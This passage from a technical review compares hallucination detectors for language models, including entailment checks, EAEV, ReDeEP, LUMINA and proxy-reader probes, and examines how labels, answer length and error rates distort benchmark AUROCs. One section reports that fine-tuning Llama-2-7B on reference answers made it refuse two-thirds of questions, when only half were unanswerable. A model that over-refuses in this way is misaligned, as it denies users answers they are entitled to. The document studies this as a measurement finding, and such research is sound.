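A support check compares the answer with the retrieved document, without using the model's uncertainty. The simplest version uses an entailment model, with the document as the premise and a statement from the answer, such as "Manchester United's stadium is Wembley", as the hypothesis. A low probability of entailment, or a high probability of contradiction, suggests a hallucination.

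Checking answers against the document with an entailment model works well for short answers but badly for long ones. In *RAGognizer*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) tested a standard entailment model, DeBERTa-v3, on short answers to PopQA questions. Its AUROC was 0.934 when the document contradicted what models had probably learned in training and 0.974 when the two agreed. On the question-answering part of RAGTruth, where responses average 119 words, its AUROC was only 0.533. A single unsupported detail may barely change the model's overall judgement of a long response.

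Checkers built for this purpose did better on the same part of RAGTruth. Two open checkers, MiniCheck and HHEM-2.1, had AUROCs of 0.631 and 0.717. LettuceDetect, which labels individual tokens, reached 0.919, but it had been trained on RAGTruth. On a different set of questions about documents, its AUROC fell to 0.658, while MiniCheck's rose to 0.835.

*Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification* (EAEV) instead checks the names, numbers and noun phrases in an answer one by one. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe these steps:

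1. Find the passage in the documents that best matches each item.
2. Measure the match in wording, in meaning (from text vectors) and in numbers, and look for explicit contradictions.
3. Repeat the measurement after small changes, such as removing the best passage or stripping punctuation, and record the lowest support.
4. Combine repeated mentions of the same entity, and give the answer the risk score of its least reliable entity.

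The third step is meant to expose accidental matches, which should disappear when the text changes slightly. But removing the best passage also penalises a correct fact that appears only once. If one page names Old Trafford and the others do not mention the stadium, removing that page leaves the right answer unsupported.

Matching entities does not check how they are related, either. If the page mentions that the club won a cup final at Wembley, the answer "Wembley" matches the wording perfectly. The number check has a similar flaw. It divides the count of numbers that the item and the passage share by the count of all numbers in either, so a correct "1910" scores only 0.5 if the passage also contains "1941".

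Jia and colleagues use these scores to mark unsupported entities in training answers, then fine-tune a language model to reproduce the answers with the marks. On RAGTruth, the fine-tuned models had AUROCs of 0.817 (Qwen2.5-7B), 0.821 (Llama-2-7B) and 0.879 (Llama-2-13B), compared with 0.654, 0.641 and 0.660 for semantic entropy. In a removal experiment, the stability step contributed most. Because the main results come from fine-tuned models rather than directly from the scores, they do not show how reliable the matching rules are by themselves.

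### Measuring reliance on documents and stored knowledge

Other detectors look inside the model to estimate whether an answer comes from the documents or from memory. Like the ICR Probe, they treat attention as the route for information from the text and the feed-forward part as the source of stored knowledge. ReDeEP, introduced by Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, computes a score for each:

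- Context score: attention consists of many heads that work in parallel. For a given head, take the 10% of document tokens that receive the most attention, average their final hidden states and measure the cosine similarity with the hidden state of the token being generated.
- Knowledge score: apply the logit lens before and after a feed-forward part, and measure how much the predicted probabilities change, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

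The hallucination score is a weighted sum of knowledge scores minus a weighted sum of context scores, over selected layers and heads. The divergence doesn't depend on the direction of the shift, so a feed-forward part that moves probability from "Old" to "Wembley" gets the same knowledge score as one that corrects the answer by moving probability from "Wembley" to "Old".

In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher average context scores for faithful responses than for hallucinated ones. Sun and colleagues found that the heads usually attended to the right text, but the model lost the information while generating the answer. To test for cause and effect, they added noise to the heads most associated with hallucination and amplified the corresponding feed-forward parts. Both changes reduced the probability of faithful responses more than the same changes elsewhere in the model.

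On RAGTruth, the better of two versions of ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.746 for Llama-2-7B, 0.824 for Llama-2-13B and 0.752 for Llama-3-8B. Some of the baseline scores are doubtful, because the published figures for perplexity and two other baselines are the same for the 7B and 13B models to four decimal places on each of two datasets.

ReDeEP requires developers to choose heads and layers for each model. *LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) avoids this by measuring a model's reliance on the retrieved documents through changes in its output. It replaces the documents with random ones and measures how far the next-token probabilities move. The measure takes the tokens' meanings into account, so if the model is certain of one token with the real documents and of another with the random ones, the score is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two tokens' vectors.

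LUMINA estimates how much the model uses stored knowledge by using the logit lens to measure how late it settles on its final token. If that token ends with a probability of 0.8 but has only 0.2 at layer 20, layer 20 has a relative shortfall of 0.75. The measure gives later layers more weight and adjusts for each layer's entropy. Yeh and colleagues checked that it rises when they remove the documents, as it should if it reflects use of memory. However, the model could also settle late because the question is difficult.

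The table compares the methods on RAGTruth. All the measured AUROCs come from the study by Yeh and colleagues. The "task alone" column shows the shortcut described earlier, which does not use the response.

| Model | Task alone | Length-normalised entropy | ReDeEP | LUMINA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.69 | 0.696 | 0.727 | 0.765 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.79 | 0.768 | 0.806 | 0.857 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.77 | 0.761 | 0.762 | 0.769 |
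| Llama-3-8B | – | 0.707 | 0.750 | 0.745 |

For Mistral, the three methods are almost tied, and none beats the shortcut. Every method scores higher on Llama-2-13B than on Llama-2-7B, but so does the shortcut, so the larger model's errors may not be easier to detect. This does not prove that ReDeEP and LUMINA are only detecting which task the model was given. Separate results for each task would show whether they are. On HalluRAG, which contains only questions, LUMINA does much better than ReDeEP, with AUROCs of 0.915 to 0.990 compared with 0.677 to 0.787.

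Both methods assume that the retrieved documents are relevant, correct and sufficient. Yeh and colleagues relaxed this assumption by deleting up to 30% of the sentences in the documents and mixing up to 30% of them into the random documents. Performance was stable for three models but fell noticeably for Llama-2-13B. Deleting sentences simulates an incomplete document but not a false one. If the retrieved page wrongly names Wembley and the model relies on it heavily, both methods will tend to treat the answer as safe.

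### Detecting errors in text from closed models

Reliance scores need internal signals, which closed commercial models do not expose. In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) instead have a small open model read the document, the question and the finished answer in one run, and their detector uses that model's internal signals. The idea is that any model reading "Wembley" after a page about Old Trafford should show signs of the mismatch, whichever model wrote the answer.

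The detector combines 18 types of feature, including how much each attention head attends to the document while the model processes the answer, how concentrated that attention is, the size of the feed-forward outputs and several logit-lens readings. It also uses simple word overlap and the score from the HHEM support checker. One component of the classifier assigns more than 88% of its feature importance to two attention features.

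Singh and colleagues tested seven readers with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. With a classifier trained on RAGTruth, all seven had AUROCs between 0.814 and 0.837. A 3-billion-parameter Llama did slightly better than an 8-billion-parameter one. The researchers conclude that small readers are good enough and that all seven outperform ReDeEP.

The narrow range may also arise because features such as answer length and word overlap could reveal which generator wrote a response and for which task. The test mixes responses from all six generators and all three tasks, and knowing only the generator and the task would give a score of about 0.84. The study has no separate results for the real generators because its processed data lacks those labels. Its "per-generator" figures come from artificial groups of responses.

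The comparison with ReDeEP is also uneven. The baseline AUROCs of 0.733 and 0.746 are for Llama-2-7B alone, and ReDeEP reached 0.824 for the 13B model, but the baseline F1 scores match ReDeEP's results for Llama-3-8B. The test responses also differ. Singh and colleagues used 15,090 responses, six for each of the 2,515 inputs outside RAGTruth's official test portion.

On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of fact-checking tasks not used in training, the readers averaged 67% to 70% accuracy over the two classes, while a version of MiniCheck reached 75%. Singh and colleagues attribute the gap to document length, since they cut training documents to 1,200 characters and the LLM-AggreFact documents average about 3,000. They have not yet shown that training on longer documents closes the gap. For now, a dedicated support checker, which also needs only text, seems the safer choice for unfamiliar material.

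### Training the generator with a detector

Ridder and colleagues use detection to change the model that writes the answers. They attach a small classifier, called a detection head, to a middle layer of the generator. Ordinary probes leave the model unchanged, but here both learn together by minimising

total loss = next-token loss + λ × detection loss

with λ set to 1. The detection loss also adjusts small trainable additions to the generator's layers, so training pushes its hidden states to separate supported tokens from hallucinated ones.

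The training data consists of questions about facts added to Wikipedia with references dated after 23 May 2024, too recent for the models to have learned. For about half of the questions, the researchers withheld the passage with the answer and supplied similar but useless ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the hallucinated tokens in the models' responses. Its labels had an F1 score of 95.4 on 100 responses that one person checked.

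The table shows how often Llama-2-7B hallucinated on new questions of this kind.

| Version | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.0% | 70.9% |
| Trained on reference answers only | 60.9% | 26.8% |
| Trained with the detection head | 15.5% | 11.1% |

Examples of refusal are evidently not enough to teach a model when to refuse. Training on reference answers alone made the model refuse too often. It declined two-thirds of the questions, though only half were unanswerable. Joren and colleagues saw the opposite when they fine-tuned a Mistral model on data in which "I don't know" replaced 20% of the answers. On multi-step questions, the fine-tuned model abstained less than the original (2.2% against 11.8%) and gave more wrong answers (74.8% against 59.4%).

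The detection head may not account for all of the improvement. Training it requires responses with labelled errors, so the two trained versions probably learned from different texts as well as different objectives. The improvement was also much smaller for a newer model, Qwen3-4B, which hallucinated in 5.6% of its responses before training and 3.6% after.

As a detector, the trained Qwen model had an AUROC of 0.949 on the type of data it was trained on and 0.874 on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, which it had not trained on. It did worse on PopQA questions without a document (0.693), as did every other method in the comparison. A detector that learns to recognize whether a document supports an answer has little evidence to use when there is no document.

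### Could LI check the documents before the model answers?

Most of these methods need an answer to examine. LI needs only the question and the context, so a system could compute it straight after the search. A low score could trigger another search or a refusal before the model generates anything.

At best, this would catch searches that return nothing relevant or only part of the information. LI cannot show whether the model will ignore a good document, because it is calculated before the model starts answering. It also cannot detect a false document, because a page that names Wembley as the club's stadium should help predict the question about as much as one that names Old Trafford.

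Search results would also be harder for LI than the passages in its main experiments, where Kim and colleagues supply one passage per question. Pages about Manchester United share words with the question whether or not they name the stadium, so a failed search could still produce a high score. Scoring each page separately would prevent nine useless pages from hiding a good one, but it would miss answers that require facts from two pages.

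No detector comparison in this section includes LI. The closest evidence is Liu, Qi and colleagues' study of pointwise mutual information, but the documents for each question always included one with the answer, so the results do not show whether such a score can detect a failed search.

The 115 cases that Joren and colleagues labelled would be a good first test of LI. In some of them, the documents share names with the question but don't contain enough information to answer it, and LI seems most likely to fail on these. Gemini agreed with the labels 93% of the time, which is a high standard, but LI would take less compute.

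## How far can published detection scores be trusted?

A detector's AUROC depends on the labels that mark each test answer as right or wrong. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers from 2020 to early 2026 on uncertainty scores. In 61 of them (91%), software assigned these labels, and only 14 of those 61 papers checked the labels against human judgement.

### How test answers get their labels

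Researchers mostly label answers in one of three ways:

- Word overlap: software compares the answer with a reference answer and accepts it if they share enough words.
- Judging model: a language model reads the question, the reference answer and the new answer, and decides whether the new answer is correct.
- People: annotators make the same decision by hand, which is slower and more expensive.

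The usual overlap measure, ROUGE-L, is 2L divided by the total number of words in the two texts, where L is the length of the longest word sequence they share. Many studies count an answer as correct if it scores above 0.3 against the reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of how labels affect detection scores, gives examples of answers that this rule mislabels. In one, a model is asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and replies, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference is "1813", so the score is 2 × 1/(12 + 1), or 0.15, and the correct answer is labelled a hallucination. In another, the wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and is accepted.

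With a one-word reference, any answer of six or more words scores at most 2/7, or 0.29. It fails even if it is right.

Three people rated each of 200 answers that Mistral-7B gave to NQ-Open, a set of Google search questions, as a check on overlap labels and on labels from a judging model, GPT-4o-mini. Both methods found 95.7% of the hallucinations, but their precision (the share of flagged answers that people also considered wrong) was 0.401 for overlap and 0.736 for the judging model. These figures imply that people judged 70 of the 200 answers wrong and that each method caught 67 of them. Overlap also flagged 100 of the 130 correct answers, while the judging model flagged 24.

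The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so neither method's precision here estimates its precision on a typical set of answers. The comparison still shows that overlap labels can fail badly on wordy answers.

### Detection scores under new labels

The researchers then evaluated detectors on two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three datasets, first with overlap labels and then with the judging model's labels. The table shows AUROCs for Mistral on NQ-Open. EigenScore measures how much the hidden states vary across sampled answers, and eRank measures how many directions the hidden states of one answer spread over.

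| Score | Overlap labels | Judging model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Semantic entropy moves from last place in this table to first. Perplexity falls by 0.268, which is 31.5% of its original score of 0.852. The study's headline figure of 45.9% divides that difference by the lower score instead. Since guessing already gives 0.5, perplexity loses about three-quarters of its advantage over chance.

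For Llama, however, the average over the three datasets rose slightly for both semantic entropy (0.751 to 0.760) and perplexity (0.715 to 0.725). Mistral's results changed more because it often didn't follow the instruction to answer briefly. Its accuracy on NQ-Open was 7.8% when measured by overlap and 39.0% when graded by the judging model. Adding five examples of short answers to the prompt usually made the AUROCs from the two sets of labels more similar.

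### Answer length as a detector

Labels based on overlap with a reference answer mark long answers as wrong, so any score that rises with length will appear to detect hallucinations. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, compared with 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy. Repeating the content of Mistral's answers four times raised one AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964 without adding any information.

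*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) proves that a test is biased when the detector and the labels both depend on a third factor, and identifies length as one such factor.

Length remained useful with the judging model's labels, because wrong answers tended to be longer. With example answers in the prompt, the AUROCs averaged over the three datasets were:

| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
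|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length across ten answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |

A new detector should therefore have to outperform the best length measure. Semantic entropy does so for both models, but only by 0.02.

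### Errors by the judging model

Judging models are better than word overlap, but *The Illusion of Progress* acknowledges that they have their own biases and limitations. Its judging model put refusals in a separate category, which the researchers counted as hallucinations. With example answers in the prompt, Llama refused 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions, so the AUROC for Llama on that dataset partly measures how well a detector recognises refusals. *OpenHalDet*, which also used GPT-4o-mini for its labels, left refusals out.

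*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* also recommends using a language model to label the answers, but warns against using the same model in the detector. The labels and the detector could then share mistakes, which would make the detector look better than it is.

Even random labelling errors lower an AUROC. If half the answers are wrong and the judging model mislabels a random 10% of each class, an AUROC of A becomes 0.8A + 0.1. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 drops to 0.82 and one at 0.60 drops to 0.58, so the gap between them narrows but their order stays the same. The order can change if the errors depend on something that also affects the detectors' scores, such as answer length.

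Ilia and Aziz found both effects. They collected human labels for 100 answers in each of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and compared the AUROCs of seven uncertainty scores under human and automatic labels. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.92 with human labels. Automatic labels that agreed well with the human ones (F1 above 0.7) still lowered it by 0.11 on average, but lowered the AUROC of the weakest uncertainty score by only 0.07. Labelling methods with similar F1 could also rank the uncertainty scores quite differently.

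*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates how often a judging model accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones, using a set of answers that people have also labelled. Those two rates can correct an overall error rate, but not an AUROC, which also depends on which answers the model mislabels. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend computing the AUROC on a sample twice, once with human labels and once with automatic ones. In their experiments, fairly small samples were enough to tell good labelling methods from bad ones.

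### Do benchmarks agree on the best detector?

The results for semantic entropy vary widely between studies:

| Study and test | Semantic entropy | Best score in the test |
|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Progress*, Llama-3.1-8B, three datasets | 0.760 | Semantic entropy, 0.760 |
| Ilia and Aziz, Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.76 | Stated confidence, 0.92 |
| *OpenHalDet*, Llama-3.1-8B, eight question datasets | 0.625 | PRISM (a trained probe), 0.820 |
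| *HalluScan*, four small models, three datasets | 0.527 | Self-evaluation, 0.688 |

Three of the four tests use the same model, so the choice of model cannot explain all of the disagreement. The datasets, prompts and labels also differ. In Ilia and Aziz's study, which used human labels, five different scores ranked first across the 12 combinations, and semantic entropy was never one of them. Each combination had only 100 answers, so some of those first-place results could be due to chance.

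In *OpenHalDet*, Li and colleagues found that rankings also changed with the task. Trained probes were best at spotting faulty tool calls, with AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93 across four models. On one-sentence news summaries, the best detector reached only 0.67 to 0.70. The ICR Probe, which had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.84 in its developers' tests, averaged 0.58 to 0.61 on OpenHalDet's questions. Li and colleagues trained and tested each probe on different parts of the same dataset, so even the high scores do not show that a probe works on new subjects.

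*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), the last row of the table, is a benchmark of six detectors. It uses 600 answers from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, each of which answered 50 questions from each of three datasets. Cherif labelled the answers by automatically comparing them with reference answers. Self-evaluation, in which the model rates its own answer, ranked first when he pooled all the answers. When he averaged the AUROCs for each combination of model and dataset, agreement among five samples ranked first, with 0.686 against 0.627.

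Pooling these datasets is misleading because their error rates differ so much: 93% on TruthfulQA, 74% on Natural Questions and 2.5% on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. As with RAGTruth, a score based only on these error rates would beat all six detectors, with a pooled AUROC of 0.91. The AUROC of 0.932 for agreement among samples on ARC-Challenge is also weak evidence, because the dataset has only five errors, all by one model.

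Three of the detectors, including semantic entropy, tended to give correct answers higher scores than wrong ones. Cherif reversed these detectors' scores, which turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A. After the reversal, the retrieval-based detector had a pooled AUROC of only 0.454, so its pooled AUROC must have been 0.546 before.

The *OpenHalDet* benchmark may reverse detector scores that point the wrong way. Its main results contain more than 500 AUROCs, about 30 of them below 0.52 but none below 0.5. Without reversal, useless detectors should land on both sides of 0.5. A user without labelled answers would not know when to reverse the scores.

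### New subjects, long answers and reasoning

A threshold that works on one dataset can fail on another. Cherif chose thresholds on one dataset and applied them to the others. Thresholds from TruthfulQA had an F1 score of 0.82 on Natural Questions but only 0.06 on ARC-Challenge, where errors are rare. Even the 0.82 is lower than the 0.85 that flagging every Natural Questions answer would score.

Results can also fail to transfer between datasets whose errors arose in different ways. Belikova and Rykov distinguish natural errors, errors that researchers provoke (for instance by withholding a necessary passage), and synthetic errors that researchers insert into a text. A detector trained on synthetic errors may learn to recognise traces of the insertion method, which natural errors lack.

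Most of the evidence concerns short answers. A single label on a long answer doesn't show which statement is wrong, but annotators disagree about exactly which words to mark. Belikova and Rykov compared each annotator's marks on 154 texts with what the majority of the other annotators marked. The average F1 was 0.288 when the marked passages had to match exactly and 0.653 when partial overlap counted. A detector as good as a typical annotator could therefore get either score, depending on the measure.

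Methods that compare whole answers can perform poorly on step-by-step solutions. On school mathematics problems in *OpenHalDet*, semantic entropy scored close to chance for both Llama models (0.51 and 0.52), although other methods that compare samples reached 0.77 to 0.81. This is probably because two correct solutions with different steps rarely entail each other, so the software counts them as different answers.

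There is less evidence on models that reason at length before they answer. Pesaranghader and Li describe a method called RACE, which measures the uncertainty of the reasoning R and the answer A to a question Q together:

H(R, A | Q) = H(R | Q) + H(A | Q) − I(R, A | Q)

Suppose a model rejects a mortgage application in all ten samples, but five cite one income rule and five cite another. The entropy of the answers is 0 bits and the entropy of the reasoning is 1 bit, so the combined score is 1 bit. The combined score shows that the reasoning is unstable even though the answer is stable. If all ten samples cite the same wrong rule, the combined score is 0 bits and doesn't detect the error.

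### What an alarm means

How useful an alarm is depends on how common errors are, which AUROC does not take into account. Suppose a detector catches 80% of wrong answers and also flags 20% of correct ones. If the scores for wrong and correct answers follow bell curves of equal width, the detector's AUROC is about 0.88, better than most of the results above.

Among 1,000 answers of which 5% are wrong, the detector catches 40 of the 50 errors and flags 190 of the 950 correct answers. Only 40 of its 230 alarms, or 17%, are real. The same detector gives very different results at other error rates:

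| Wrong answers per 1,000 | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 195 | 9% |
| 50 | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 200 | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| 740 | 592 | 52 | 92% |

The last row has the error rate that *HalluScan* reports for Natural Questions. A detector that looks precise on such a benchmark may produce mostly false alarms for a model that is usually right. As models improve, the share of alarms that are real falls unless the detector improves too.

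### Choosing a threshold

The best threshold depends on the cost of a missed error, M, and the cost of a false alarm, F. If p is the probability that an answer is wrong, letting it through costs p × M on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p) × F. Flagging is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed error is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the system should flag any answer with more than a 1 in 21 (about 4.8%) chance of being wrong.

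This rule requires calibrated probabilities, which most detectors do not provide. A developer can instead try several thresholds on labelled answers and add up the penalties at each one. The table shows this for 1,000 answers with 50 errors, using invented but plausible detection rates and a penalty of 1 for each false alarm.

| Threshold | Missed errors | False alarms | Total if a miss costs 5 | Total if it costs 20 | Total if it costs 100 |
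|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 50 | 0 | 250 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| High | 30 | 19 | 169 | 619 | 3,019 |
| Medium | 10 | 190 | 240 | 390 | 1,190 |
| Low | 2 | 475 | 485 | 515 | 675 |
| Flag everything | 0 | 950 | 950 | 950 | 950 |

The high threshold gives the lowest overall penalty when each miss carries a penalty of 5, the medium threshold when it is 20, and the low threshold when it is 100. When the penalty per miss is 5, the medium threshold is barely better than having no detector.

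The labelled answers should be to questions from the system's own users, because error rates and detection scores change with the subject. They should also include enough errors to estimate the catch rate precisely. If a detector catches 80% of 50 errors, that estimate has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points.

### After an alarm

Pesaranghader and Li, who work at the Canadian bank CIBC, argue that the response to an alarm should match the cause of the error. If the model's information is out of date, for example, retrieving current documents is a better remedy than retraining the model. The main options are:

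- Retrieve: the system looks up the fact and compares it with the answer. In their example, a model gives the Bank of Canada's policy rate as 4.25%, and the central bank's latest data shows 5.00%.
- Ask back: the system asks the user to clarify an ambiguous question.
- Abstain: the system withholds the answer.
- Send to a person: an employee checks the answer. Pesaranghader and Li suggest this for uncertain figures that a model has extracted from financial documents.

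Because a missing fact and an ambiguous question can both raise an uncertainty score, the score alone often cannot show which response is appropriate.

In the example with 230 alarms, abstaining whenever an alarm is raised would cut the error rate from 5% overall to 1.3% among the remaining 770 answers, but it would withhold 190 correct answers. Having a person check every alarm, at two minutes each, would take almost eight hours and find 40 errors.

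Before a person reviews the flagged answers, the system can automatically check each one against retrieved documents. Suppose this check confirms 90% of the real errors and clears 80% of the false alarms. That leaves 36 errors and 38 correct answers to review, so nearly half of the remaining alarms are real. This calculation assumes that the check is equally accurate on flagged and unflagged answers. It will do worse if it tends to misjudge the same answers as the detector.

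None of these responses helps with the ten unflagged errors. Pesaranghader and Li recommend measuring calibration error to guard against confident mistakes. Measuring it can show that a model is overconfident in general, but not which of its confident answers are wrong. Checking unflagged answers at random finds few of the errors, because a sample of 100 from the 770 would contain only about one.
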